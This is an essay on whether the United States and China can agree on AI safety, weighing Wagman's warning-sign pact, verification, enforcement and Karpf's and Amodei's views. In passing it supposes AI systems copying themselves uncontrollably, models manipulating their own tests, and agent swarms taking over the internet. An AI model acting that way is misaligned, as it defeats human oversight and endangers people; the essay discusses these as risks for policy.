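Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries can make a pact without trusting each other. They disagree about privacy, censorship and military AI, and Wagman doesn't expect that to change. But neither gains if AI systems copy themselves uncontrollably or help someone make a biological weapon. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as a sudden increase in computing power or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. If the signs appeared and safeguards hadn't kept up, both sides would slow or pause particular kinds of work.

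Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating detectable enough, and the consequences serious enough, that states are better off complying, which is the argument from self-interest applied to states. A low detection rate could be enough for that, but not if either side thought that cheating might win the race outright, and many officials in both countries may think so.

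Some of her warning signs are also easier to observe than others. Governments could track a rival's computing power largely from outside. To learn how much of the rival's research was done by AI, or whether its models were trying to manipulate their tests, they would need the kind of access that great powers have nearly always refused. A pact limited to the visible signs would be easier to make, but developers could do as the navies did and shift their effort to whatever it left out, such as getting more from the same chips.

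It is also unclear who would impose the costs. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The task force isn't based on a treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. That works well against a small country that needs foreign banks. The United States and China could punish each other through trade and technology, but they already do so for other reasons, and a country has no reason to comply if it will be punished anyway.

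Other writers expect commercial pressure to defeat restraint among AI companies before it can extend to China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". He points out that Anthropic was leading that race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. A leader has an interest in rules that keep every company in its current place, which is a reason to examine the details of Amodei's plan closely but doesn't make the plan wrong. Companies further behind have an even stronger interest in resisting a rule that would stop them from catching up.

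Karpf is less pessimistic than he sounds. He writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and that regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he doubts that the companies should write and police the rules themselves. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants Congress to pass a law. They differ mainly over how much to rely on the companies until it does.

A law could settle the problem among American companies, because a government can inspect and fine them, but it can't do that to China. American policy also gives China some reason for suspicion. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls that deny it the best chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as an offer to slow down together while China stays behind, with inspectors in Chinese data centres to confirm it, even if an American can see two separate precautions. The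 controls also give Chinese buyers a motive to hide the chips they get, which makes any later count of those chips less reliable.

Time is the other difficulty. The missile treaty of 1987 took seven years from the first talks, even though the two governments already knew a great deal about each other's missiles. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is roughly right, the inspections that an ambitious pact needs won't be ready in time, and the first agreement with China will have to cover only things that each side can already see.
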